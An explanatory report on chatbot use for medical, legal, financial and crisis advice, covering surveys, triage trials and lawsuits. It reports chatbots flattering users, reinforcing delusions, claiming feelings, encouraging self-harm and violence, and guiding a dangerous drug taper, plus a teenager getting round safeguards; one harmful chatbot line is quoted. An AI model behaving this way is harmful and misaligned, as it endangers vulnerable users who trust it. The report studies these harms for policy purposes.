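# Chatbots in health, legal, financial and crisis settings: the evidence on harms and the options for regulation

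## What are high-stakes uses of chatbots, and how common are they?

A chatbot is a computer program that answers questions and holds conversations in ordinary language. OpenAI released the best-known one, ChatGPT, in 2022, and Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and many others followed. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that about half of American adults use a chatbot and roughly a quarter do so daily. Most of this use carries little risk, because people are looking things up, getting help at work or amusing themselves. But they also ask about symptoms, suicidal thoughts, lawsuits and savings. Legislators wrote most of the rules on professional advice before programs like these existed.

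A use of a chatbot is high-stakes if a wrong answer can cause someone to lose their health, life, legal rights or savings. Medicine, crisis support, law and personal finance have little else in common, and separate regulators normally oversee them. The case for treating them together is that people may take much longer to discover bad advice in these fields than they would a bad recipe. Someone misinformed about a lump or the deadline for an appeal may find out months later, or may never connect the loss with the advice.

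In a May 2026 poll by the health-policy research organisation KFF (2026), 44% of American adults had little or no confidence that they could tell true health information from false when it came from a chatbot. Regular users were more confident (69% were confident, against 51% of people who used AI for health occasionally or never), but this does not show that they were better at telling the two apart. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that about 95% of people who use chatbots for health find the information at least somewhat helpful. These ratings do not measure accuracy either, because a person who cannot spot a wrong answer will presumably rate it as helpful too.

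A human who gave the same advice for a living would usually need a licence or owe the client a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable care. Doctors and lawyers need licences. Certified financial planners in the United States have a fiduciary duty to act in the client's best interests. Morga (2026) writes in *Some US Adults Are Using AI For Financial Guidance* that AI cannot fulfil this duty because it lacks a complete understanding of the person's finances and goals. That reason may weaken as chatbots gain access to bank accounts and medical records, but there will still be no adviser who could lose a licence over the answer. Crisis support fits the pattern least well because unlicensed volunteers answer many helplines, although an organisation trains and supervises them.

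### General-purpose, companion and specialised chatbots

General-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are offered by their makers for any task. Companion chatbots, such as Character.AI and Replika, are marketed by their makers for friendship, romance or emotional support. Specialised products serve a single field or profession. Wysa and Therabot offer therapy exercises, for example, and legal research software serves lawyers. Professionals have adopted AI quickly. Seventy per cent of attorneys at law firms use it at work at least once a week, according to Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026). Unlike a tenant facing eviction, an attorney has the training to check the output and a career at risk if it is wrong.

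The labels matter in law because rules often depend on the purpose a maker states for its product. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), an editorial in *eClinicalMedicine*, notes that regulators typically treat purpose-built health tools as medical devices, while general-purpose platforms fall outside the traditional frameworks.

The labels are a poor description of what people actually do. In early 2026 OpenAI gave a limited group of users a separate space in ChatGPT for health questions. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 70% of their health conversations took place outside it, often because a health question came up while the person was doing something else, such as planning a meal. The company then let users bring their medical records into any conversation. OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a similar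 feature for money, which connects the chatbot to accounts at more than 12,000 financial institutions, and warns that ChatGPT is no replacement for professional financial advice.

People also seek company from chatbots that are not sold as companions. Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), which advises the state's legislature, reviewed the evidence on companionship and concluded that policy gains nothing from separating companion chatbots from other chatbots that people use for company. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026) attributes the risks to the underlying technology and to design features such as flattery and the prolonging of conversations, whatever the product's label. This seems right about the source of the risks, but marketing still matters, because a company that sells a chatbot as a friend should expect users to confide in it.

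### How a chatbot produces an answer

All these products use a large language model (LLM), a program that developers train on vast amounts of text. The model works on small pieces of text called tokens, each a word or part of a word. It uses the conversation so far to calculate how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Because the choice usually involves some chance, the same question can get different answers, and even the developers cannot know in advance what a given user will read.

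This procedure does not include checking sentences against a record of facts. The likely continuation is usually true when the training text covers a subject well. When coverage is thin, as with a rare drug interaction or the judgment of a minor court, the continuation still has the right form, such as a dose in milligrams or a case name and year, but it may not correspond to anything real. A false statement that a model presents as fact is called a hallucination. Many chatbots can now search the web before they answer, which gives the model better material, but the model composes the reply in the same way and can still misstate what the search finds. The *eClinicalMedicine* editorial cites an experiment in which researchers planted an invented detail in clinical prompts. Depending on the model, the answers accepted or elaborated on that detail in 50% to 83% of cases. The researchers were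 trying to provoke the error, so these are not rates for everyday questions, but users do sometimes include false premises in their questions by mistake.

Sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with and flatter the user, can arise when developers adjust the model after its first round of training. They typically use people's judgments about which of two answers is better, and people tend to like answers that agree with them, so the adjustment can reward agreement along with accuracy. *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*, a study by the British law-reform charity JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab, reports evidence that training chatbots to be friendly and validating makes them more prone to mistakes and more likely to reinforce false beliefs. One participant in the study described a possible medical negligence claim and asked whether the chatbot agreed with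 their assessment. A sycophantic model will tend to say yes to such a question instead of looking for weaknesses in the claim, as a good lawyer would.

### How many people ask about health

Health is the best-measured high-stakes use. In a poll of 1,343 American adults in February and March 2026, KFF (2026) found that 32% had used AI for health information or advice in the past year, with 29% asking about their physical health and 16% about their mental health. A later KFF poll found that by May, 29% of adults were using AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024.

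Pew Research Center's estimates of how many adults use chatbots for health vary with the question. In February 2026, 20% said they used chatbots to get medical advice, according to *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*. In June, 34% told Pew they used them for at least one of eight health-related reasons. Wording probably explains more of this gap than four months of growth does, since a person who asks a chatbot to explain a blood test may not think of the reply as medical advice.

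The riskiest questions are those whose answers decide what a person does next. Kikuchi and colleagues report that a quarter of American adults use chatbots to diagnose symptoms and 15% use them to help decide whether to see a doctor. KFF puts the latter figure at 16%. Of the people who had asked AI about their physical health, 58% later followed up with a doctor or other provider, compared with 42% of those who had asked about their mental health. We cannot tell from a poll whether the lack of a follow-up mattered, because that depends on what the person had asked.

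Some users would get no advice without a chatbot. About one in five users told KFF that a major reason for using AI was that they could not afford to see a health care provider, and about as many gave having no regular provider or being unable to get an appointment as a major reason. Among users under 30, the shares were 29% and 38%, respectively. Thirty percent of uninsured adults had asked AI about their mental health, compared with 14% of insured adults.

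OpenAI's counts are far larger because they cover the world. In January 2026 it reported that over 230 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health and wellness, and by July it reported more than 300 million. These figures are the company's own, and they include questions about diet and exercise routines as well as emergencies. In a study of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, cited in *CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026), nearly one in five concerned the user's own symptoms or a condition. Questions about personal symptoms and emotional health became more common in the evening and at night, when most clinics are shut.

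All the survey figures probably understate exposure, because many people who read the AI summaries that now appear above search results would not describe this as asking a chatbot. Gottfried and colleagues found that six in ten American adults read these summaries.

### Emotional support and crisis

Pew Research Center found that one in ten American adults uses chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% use them for companionship. Among adults under 30, about one in five uses them for emotional support. Other surveys give higher numbers. In a survey by the UK's AI Security Institute, cited by JCOTS, around a third of respondents had used chatbots for emotional support within a year. The surveys' samples and questions differ too much for these figures to show a trend or a difference between countries.

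None of the polls measures crisis use. The best available estimates come from OpenAI, which scanned ChatGPT traffic in 2025 for signs of acute distress. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives an initial estimate that about 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations containing "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". OpenAI also estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap, so the percentages cannot be added together.

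According to OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), the company had more than 800 million regular users by January 2026, and 0.15% of 800 million is 1.2 million people a week. This estimate may be too high, because even a good detector produces many false alarms when a condition is rare. If one person in 10,000 has a disease and a test wrongly flags one healthy person in 1,000, the test will flag about ten healthy people for each sick one. OpenAI acknowledges that its system accepts some false positives to catch more real cases. The estimate could also be too low, because the system can miss people who never state their intentions openly.

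### Law and money

The JUSTICE study offers the most direct evidence on how often people use chatbots for legal problems. Between December 2025 and January 2026 it surveyed 3,287 people in the UK, of whom 1,428 had been in a legal dispute in the previous two years. Of those, 233 (16.3%) had used a chatbot for help with the dispute. The share was 26% among people aged 18 to 24 and 10% among those aged 55 to 64. The study recruited through Prolific, an online platform whose members are probably more comfortable with software than the average person, so the true national share may be lower.

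Participants asked about faulty goods, tenancy deposits, evictions, dismissals and debts, common problems that legal aid mostly does not cover. Only 6% of the chatbot users relied on the chatbot alone. Chatbot users consulted an average of 3.7 sources of help, compared with 1.9 for everyone else. But they were less likely to have consulted a solicitor (33.9% compared with 44.6%), and the survey cannot show whether the chatbot replaced the solicitor or whether they could not have afforded one anyway.

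Among American adults who sought financial guidance in the past year, 18% used AI for it, according to Kemp's *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance*, a study by the polling company Gallup and the investment firm Edward Jones. Three-quarters of adults had sought guidance, so this comes to 13% or 14% of all adults. People under financial stress were somewhat more likely to use AI (21% of those seeking guidance) than people whose finances supported the life they wanted (15%), and far less likely to have a professional adviser.

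People ask chatbots about money more often than they act on the answers. A quarter of the 1,000 American adults surveyed in March 2026 had used AI in some way for their finances or investing, according to Verasight's *Three-quarters of Americans haven't used AI to manage money or investments*. Only 9% had made a decision about saving, budgeting or spending based on what the AI told them, and 5% had made a specific investment. OpenAI says more than 200 million people a month ask ChatGPT about budgets, investments and financial plans.

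### Control before release and liability after harm

Governments have two basic ways to control a risky product or service. They can set conditions it must meet before it reaches the public, or they can make the provider pay for any harm it does afterwards. Doctors face both, since they must qualify before they treat anyone, and patients can sue them for injuries caused by carelessness.

The advance control most often proposed for chatbots is pre-deployment testing, which would require a system to pass safety tests before the public could use it. Testing can reveal failures before anyone gets hurt. But testers have to know what to test, and a general-purpose chatbot has no single use. Products also change quickly. Nine months after OpenAI published its estimates of suicidal conversations alongside test results for a version of GPT-5, it was offering paying users GPT-5.6 Sol. AI companies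 already run many tests of their own before release, but JCOTS finds a lack of independent testing that outsiders can verify.

Liability law compensates people after they have been harmed, which is too late for those who die. Under negligence law, the injured person must show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Under strict product liability, the person must show that a defect in the product caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. The prospect of paying compensation gives a company a reason to make its product safer in advance, without a regulator having to predict every danger. But this works only if victims sue, and many will not. They may not realise that the advice was wrong, or their loss may be too small to justify hiring a lawyer. When someone was already ill or suicidal, it is also hard to prove what difference a conversation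 made.

Post-market monitoring, the collection and reporting of harms once a product is in use, can support either approach, because regulators need these records to revise their tests and courts need evidence of what a company knew. A legislature can also combine the two approaches, for example with a safe harbour that protects a company from some lawsuits if it has met stated safety conditions. General-purpose chatbots now mostly do not go through the advance checks that apply to medical devices, and, according to the *eClinicalMedicine* editorial, the law on who is liable for medical harm from AI is still evolving.

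## How safe is the medical advice that chatbots give?

Chatbots now get almost perfect marks on medical licensing exams, but they can still be of little use to the people who consult them. An exam question contains all the facts needed to answer it, selected by someone who knows which facts matter. A person at home with a bad headache has to decide what to tell the chatbot and then what to do about its reply, and a mistake at either point can cancel the benefit of the model's medical knowledge.

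### A trial with members of the public

The most direct evidence on ordinary users comes from a randomised trial at the University of Oxford, which Bean, Payne and colleagues describe in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each one or two of ten written scenarios. In one, the participant plays a 20-year-old student who gets a sudden, very severe headache. Participants chose what to do, on a five-point scale from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the best choice for each, and four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

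The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. Because the assignment was random, differences in education or confidence with computers are unlikely to explain the results.

When the team gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. The two groups did not differ significantly in choosing a course of action. Only about 43% of all their choices were right, and people in every group tended to underestimate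 the urgency.

For safety, deciding what to do matters more than naming the condition. Someone with a bleed around the brain needs to go to hospital, whether or not they know the diagnosis. The trial found that chatbots gave people no measurable help with this decision, although GPT-4o on its own got it right 64.7% of the time. The trial did not show that chatbots made people's decisions worse.

Bean and colleagues found from the transcripts that a relevant condition came up in 66% to 73% of the conversations, depending on the model, compared with 91% to 99% when the models were given the whole scenario. This was partly because users left out information. In 16 of the 30 transcripts the researchers read closely, the opening message gave only some of the necessary details, though in seven of those the user mentioned further symptoms later. Some users also asked narrow questions, such as whether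 stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the model's answers could be.

The models made mistakes of their own. In one conversation with a British participant, the chatbot recommended calling part of an American phone number and then the Australian emergency line. Two participants sent very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

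More information was lost after the model replied. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of the suggestions were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. Participants had little basis for choosing, and one explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

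The participants did these tasks between August and October 2024, and the models are now several generations old. Newer models may explain more clearly which possibility is the most worrying. We cannot judge this from exam results, because in several of the scenarios the models scored above 80% on exam questions about the same conditions while the people using them scored below 20%. The set-up was also artificial. Participants could only pass on what the script said, whereas a real patient can check whether their neck is stiff if the chatbot asks. Real patients may also be frightened or in pain. It is hard to say whether they would do better or worse than the participants.

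### Whether newer models ask the right questions

Chatbots could make up for much of what users leave out if they asked questions before giving advice, as doctors do when a description is vague. Hua and colleagues tested 11 models on this in 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They rebuilt 500 cases from collections of medical dialogues and patients' questions to doctors so that each patient's story came out in up to three stages. At each stage, the model was given what the patient had revealed so far and wrote a reply. GPT-5.5 then sorted the reply into one of four actions: ask for more information, manage the problem at home, see a clinician without urgency, or get urgent care.

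When the models got only the patient's words, they chose the right action 33% to 52% of the time. A short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented raised this to between 46% and 64%. They did worst when the patient had said too little and the right action was to ask for more information. On average they did so only 19% of the time, or 33.5% with the instruction. Their most common mistake was to recommend a non-urgent appointment straight away. They did better with urgent cases, recognising about three-quarters of them.

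Some models erred towards caution and others towards reassurance. With the instruction, GPT-5.5 missed about 10% of urgent cases, but it recommended professional care in 57% of the cases where the patient could manage at home or should first have answered some questions. Google's Gemini Pro recommended professional care in only 15% of those cases but missed 37% of the urgent ones. Missing an urgent case is more dangerous for the person asking, but unnecessary referrals also do harm, because crowded emergency departments delay care for everyone in them.

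The scoring probably makes chatbots look worse at asking questions than they are, because it allows only one action per reply. In an example from Hua and colleagues, a user wrote that they felt dizzy. ChatGPT told the user to sit or lie down, listed the warning signs of a stroke and other emergencies, and ended with several questions. The researchers argue that a dizzy person would struggle to find the next step in such a reply. That is a fair criticism of the writing, but ChatGPT did ask questions.

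A length limit may also have affected 14% of the replies that the models wrote without the extra instruction, and such a limit is most likely to cut off questions at the end of a reply. GPT-5.5 drafted the cases, and a public health doctoral student and a medical trainee checked them, so experienced clinicians might dispute some of the answers that counted as correct.

### Harmful gaps in the advice

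A model that has all the facts can still give wrong advice, or correct advice that leaves out something the patient needs. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a benchmark to measure both kinds of error. Its July 2026 version contains 1,100 tasks. They started with 100 cases from Stanford Health Care in which a primary care doctor had written to a specialist for advice, and changed details to protect the patients' privacy. They then added ten variants of each case, changing only facts that should not affect the advice.

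For each case the researchers drew up a long list of possible actions, such as ordering a test, starting a drug or sending the patient to hospital. Three doctors independently rated every action on a nine-point scale, from clearly harmful to clearly necessary. A model made an error of commission if it recommended a harmful action, and an error of omission if it left out a necessary one. An error counted as potentially severe only if all three doctors had given the action the most extreme rating.

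The main comparison covered 20 recent models and four clinicians' tools that look up medical articles and guidelines before answering. Their advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The clinicians' tools made the fewest errors. Every model did worse on the altered cases, even though the changes should not have mattered. This fits the contradictory advice on the brain bleed in the Oxford trial.

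Models can give conflicting advice on the same case. A 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction after an infusion of nivolumab, a cancer drug, and wanted to continue the treatment. GPT-5.5 advised the doctor to hold the next dose and refer her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, recommended going ahead cautiously, with extra medication and a slower infusion.

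Wu and colleagues also assessed what would happen if the patient got no advice, and found the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than with any model they tested. This comparison matters where specialists are scarce and patients would otherwise face a long wait. But doing better than no advice is a low standard for a chatbot that the public uses, because someone who does not ask a chatbot may well search the web, ring a nurse or see a doctor, as the patients in these cases had already done.

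The error rates do not apply to the public either, because the cases are puzzling problems that primary care doctors sent to specialists. Everyday questions should be easier. But a doctor had written up each case with the relevant history, and a doctor would read the reply. Most patients would not notice if the advice left out a necessary blood test, as a doctor might.

Some omissions may also be less serious than they sound. The automatic grader often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it, and many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up. Wu and colleagues say the figures describe this set of cases and should not be read as the rate at which patients come to harm.

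The same team ran a randomised study of whether AI helps doctors with these cases. Each of 101 American generalist doctors wrote plans for six cases: two with conventional references and no AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. The researchers scored the plans for completeness and for harmful recommendations, giving severe errors the most weight. The doctors scored higher with access to AI.

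Doctors could have gained more from the GPT-5.4 assistant. They sent it only 1.8 messages per case on average and often left its good suggestions out of their plans. Even with its help, they scored below many of the AI systems working alone. If they had added everything GPT-5.4 recommended, their plans would have scored higher than both their original plans and the model's own, because the doctors and the model tended to miss different things.

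Like the Oxford participants, the doctors failed to act on some of the chatbot's good advice, but they still benefited from using it. This may be because their training helped them recognise good suggestions, because they used a newer model, or both. Finding out which mattered more would require a trial of a recent model with members of the public.

### The dispute over missed emergencies

In a 2026 study in *Nature Medicine*, Ramaswamy and colleagues reported that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's separate space for health questions, under-triaged 51.6% of clear emergencies. This figure has attracted more concern than any other about consumer products. Hua and colleagues note that ChatGPT Health also over-triaged 64.8% of the cases that people could safely manage at home.

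The researchers used 60 case descriptions written by clinicians, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and gender. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four letters, from A (monitor the problem at home) to D (go to an emergency department now). The researchers told it to rely only on the information in the message and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question first.

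Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), a team at Macquarie University in Sydney, re-examined the released data in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They found that the headline number represents 33 failures in 64 answers, all about only four of the descriptions. Those four cover an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 failures. A doctor on the team who reviewed a sample of the cases did not agree that the asthma patient, who could still speak in full sentences, had to go to an emergency department at once.

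The team then gave the 60 descriptions to six recent models, either in the original wording or rewritten as a patient might put it. For each wording, they tested the models both when told to answer with a letter and when free to answer in their own words. Two of the six, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also converted all the free answers into letters.

| Wording and type of answer | Acceptable answers, all 60 cases | Under-triage, four emergencies |
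|---|---|---|
| Original wording, letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, free answer | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's wording, free answer | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's wording, letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Overall accuracy differs little between formats, but the rate of missed emergencies is three times as high in the worst format as in the best. The replies on ketoacidosis show why. When the case gave symptoms but no test results, the models typically advised the patient to check their glucose and ketones now, see someone that day, and go to an emergency department if the readings were high or they had no way to check. The judging models often scored this advice as C (see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours), which counts as under-triage. When the same message ended by requiring a single-letter answer, the models chose the more urgent D every time.

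Fraile Navarro and colleagues dropped a general claim from an earlier version of their paper, that natural conversation restores the models' performance. Their first experiment had strongly supported it. On one asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the emergency department in none of 25 attempts when it had to answer with a letter, and in all 25 when it could answer freely. But their larger experiment, which used the original cases, found a small effect in the opposite direction. They still find that the format can change the result greatly in either direction.

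The critics are right that the rate is weak evidence of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general, because it rests on only two illnesses and the correct answer for one of them is disputed. But they have not shown that the product is safe, and they could not test it because OpenAI did not offer it in their region. Even without the asthma cases, five of ChatGPT Health's 32 answers on ketoacidosis, which everyone agrees can be fatal, did not tell the patient to go to an emergency department.

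The remaining disagreement is about whether it is safe to tell someone to see a doctor today and to go to hospital if a reading is high. The doctor on the Sydney team judged 20 of 23 sampled replies to be safe. A careful patient with a ketone meter would probably do well with such advice. But the advice relies on the patient to take the reading and act on it, and the Oxford participants often failed to use what the chatbot had told them when making their final decision.

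### Injuries that people blame on chatbots

In the experiments, people and models dealt with one problem at a time, and nobody was ill. Several lawsuits against OpenAI, by contrast, describe sick people who relied on ChatGPT for weeks or months. The plaintiffs' claims about the chatbot's part in their injuries are allegations.

Bowen Wan, a Seattle woman with severe epilepsy, died early in 2026. According to The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026), she had lost her job, was lonely, and averaged more than 1,500 messages a week to ChatGPT during 2025. The newspaper reports that the chatbot helped her cut her dose of lamotrigine, an anti-seizure drug, from 400 mg towards zero, and that it played down warning signs. Doctors considered the reduction dangerous because it could bring on seizures. Her parents sued OpenAI in a California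 court in October, alleging that ChatGPT designed the schedule for reducing her dose, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

The alleged advice could plausibly have caused Wan's death, since withdrawing an anti-seizure drug is known to cause seizures. This is not proof, because she died of sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, which also kills people who are taking their medicine. It also matters whether she had already decided to stop the drug and wanted help to do it gradually, or whether ChatGPT encouraged the idea. The full conversations might settle that.

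Scott Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in July. The News International's *OpenAI sued after ChatGPT's health advice led to medical emergency, lawsuit claims* (2026) describes his allegations. He had recurrent dizzy spells in 2025, and he alleges that GPT-4o recommended limiting his movement and staying at home. When he asked about tenderness in his groin, it allegedly said this was probably nothing dangerous. Soon afterwards he was hospitalised with a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. According to the suit, doctors thought his lack of movement had probably caused it.

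The law firms and legal organisations behind the case go further. In Tech Justice Law's *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*, they claim that the chatbot coached Winters against going to hospital and appealed to his faith to deepen his trust. He says he had serious symptoms for six weeks. If the transcripts confirm this, it is a grave example of under-triage, and the advice to keep still may have made the clots more likely. But this is a press release from the plaintiff's lawyers, who choose which messages to describe, so it is weak evidence.

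David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old from Washington, has also sued. He alleges that ChatGPT helped him select medications, told him what doses to take and reassured him when he chose to ignore his doctor, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*. He went into hospital with mental health problems in 2025, soon after he started consulting the chatbot. He was asking it about treatment for mental health struggles he already had, so the timing cannot show what caused the crisis.

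Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* describes a fourth suit, which concerns an overdose by a user named Sam Nelson. His mother says ChatGPT gave him false information and ignored the growing risk to him.

OpenAI called the Nelson case heartbreaking and said the conversations took place on an earlier version of ChatGPT that is no longer available. It has also retired GPT-4o, the model in the Winters case. In response to Winters, a spokesperson said that ChatGPT is not a doctor, and that treating chatbots as the whole story "oversimplifies a much bigger challenge". Because the old models have been retired, we can learn less about current products from these cases. The warning that ChatGPT is no substitute for a doctor is less reassuring, since some people ask a chatbot because they cannot see a doctor.

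The suits don't show how common such injuries are. With hundreds of millions of people asking ChatGPT about health, even a very low rate of harm would injure many of them, and most would never sue. But the suits do point to a possible harm that the experiments above could have missed, because none of them followed anyone for long enough. Winters's lawyers describe months of bad advice, and Wan was sending over 200 messages a day. A chatbot that wrongly agrees with a user once may do little damage, but one that keeps agreeing could help someone through every step of a dangerous plan.

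The lawsuits probably also give a skewed picture of which errors do the most damage. They are mainly about things that ChatGPT allegedly said, whereas Wu and colleagues found that most severe errors were omissions. Omissions are less likely to lead to a lawsuit, because someone whose chatbot never mentioned a test they needed has no harmful statement to show a lawyer and may never find out that anything was missing.

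## What happens when people in a mental health crisis turn to chatbots?

The leading general-purpose chatbots now usually recognise a plain statement of suicidal intent and urge the person to get help. They are less dependable when the danger builds over a long conversation, and some companion chatbots respond badly even in short ones. Most of the deaths that drew public attention to this issue came after weeks or months of conversation. In many of these cases, the only detailed account of what the chatbot wrote comes from lawyers suing its maker.

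### The main incidents

An early failure, which involved no deaths, came in 2023. The National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, was closing its staffed helpline but still offered a chatbot called Tessa. Users reported that Tessa had given them advice on losing weight, which is ordinary on a dieting website but dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. The charity acknowledged that the advice might have been harmful and took the chatbot offline. Researchers had designed Tessa to give scripted answers, but the company that ran it had since added generative AI.

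Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to characters on Character.AI. His mother sued Character.AI and Google that October, alleging that a chatbot had drawn him into a romantic and sexual relationship and encouraged him to kill himself. Character.AI said it was heartbroken and announced new safety features. In January 2026 both companies agreed to settle, so no court will decide whether the conversations caused his death.

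Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. Over months, his conversations with ChatGPT had included more than 3,000 messages about his mental health and suicidal thoughts, according to *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, 2026). His parents allege that the chatbot gave him instructions and offered to help him write a suicide note. OpenAI denies causing his death and argued in court that ChatGPT had told him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had broken its terms of use by getting round its safeguards. Both accounts could be true, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline in one message and give dangerous help in another.

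In the same month, police killed a man with schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, a death that Morrin and colleagues describe as a suicide. ChatGPT had played the part of a woman whom OpenAI had supposedly killed, and had told him, "You should want blood. You're not wrong".

Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his mother and then himself in August 2025. He had posted some of his conversations with ChatGPT online. At several points in them, the chatbot appeared to support his belief that his mother had poisoned him and was secretly monitoring him. When his mother's estate sued, OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it would review the claims. The posts are good evidence that ChatGPT reinforced his delusions, but they don't show whether he would have killed her without it.

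In a lawsuit filed in March 2026, the family of a man who died by suicide alleges that Google's Gemini first drove him to attempt what *Time* called a "mass casualty attack". Google replied that Gemini had told the man it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times.

Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026, and his family sued OpenAI in October. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, his father says that ChatGPT made Mathias believe that a person of his character was bound to suffer. According to the San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), Mathias had used ChatGPT for schoolwork since 2023. After he mentioned a book about the Stoic philosopher Marcus Aurelius, the chatbot allegedly became a kind of philosophy mentor and raised dark existential ideas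 unprompted. The family alleges that in late March he asked it whether he should kill himself, that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone, and that it later helped him schedule social media posts to appear after his death.

Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, says that Mathias had no history of mental health problems and that the police found no family or emotional cause. If so, the case would suggest that a chatbot can start a crisis as well as worsen one. But parents often do not know that a teenager is suicidal, and the police can miss other causes.

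The Habib case is one of 33 lawsuits that a San Francisco court is handling together. OpenAI argues there that ChatGPT is a service and so falls outside product liability law. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports on another suit, which a mother filed over her daughter's death. The attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI in October 2026, accusing it of endangering children and misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety, according to People's Daily's *Huit Etats américains poursuivent OpenAI en justice pour des risques présumés* (2026).

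### How chatbots reinforce delusions

Chat logs from people who believe a chatbot harmed them show more than the messages selected for a lawsuit. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages between 19 such users and chatbots, mostly GPT-4o. Users or their relatives supplied the logs, many through a support group. All 19 logs contained signs of delusional thinking. About half included a pseudoscientific theory, such as a way to travel faster than light, and about half included discussions of whether the AI was sentient.

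The researchers defined 28 kinds of message and used a language model to label the logs. In a sample that people also labelled, the model's label matched the majority's 78% of the time. The labels are therefore rough, but some patterns are too strong to result from labelling errors.

More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and 37.5% described the user or the user's ideas as very important. One chatbot told a user that an insight was "exactly the kind of thing that becomes multibillion-dollar IP". Most people could ignore such praise, but it is riskier for somebody who has begun to suspect that they have made a historic discovery. A friend would probably express some doubt at this point, whereas the chatbot encourages them to go further. The user then makes a bolder claim, and the chatbot praises that too.

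Emotional attachment built up in a similar way. In all but one of the logs, the chatbot claimed to have feelings or otherwise presented itself as sentient. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express it too within the next three messages, and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply sentience. Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. The logs don't show whether romance keeps people talking or whether people who are already attached both talk for longer and say more romantic things.

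Moore and colleagues manually checked every message that the model had labelled as suicidal or violent. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. They did worse with the 82 messages about violence towards others, discouraging it in only 16.7% of cases. The paper gives both 17% and 33% as the rate at which they encouraged violence. In one exchange, a man wanted to kill employees of an AI company because he believed it had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back, then take revenge with her beside him if he still wanted to.

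These figures come from conversations that had already gone badly, so they don't measure how often ordinary users get such replies. But they show that chatbots have behaved in several of the ways the families allege in their lawsuits.

### Why safeguards weaken in long conversations

OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards are less reliable in long conversations. Microsoft encountered a similar problem before these deaths. In 2023, it temporarily capped the length of conversations with its Bing chatbot after finding that long ones were more likely to depart from the intended tone.

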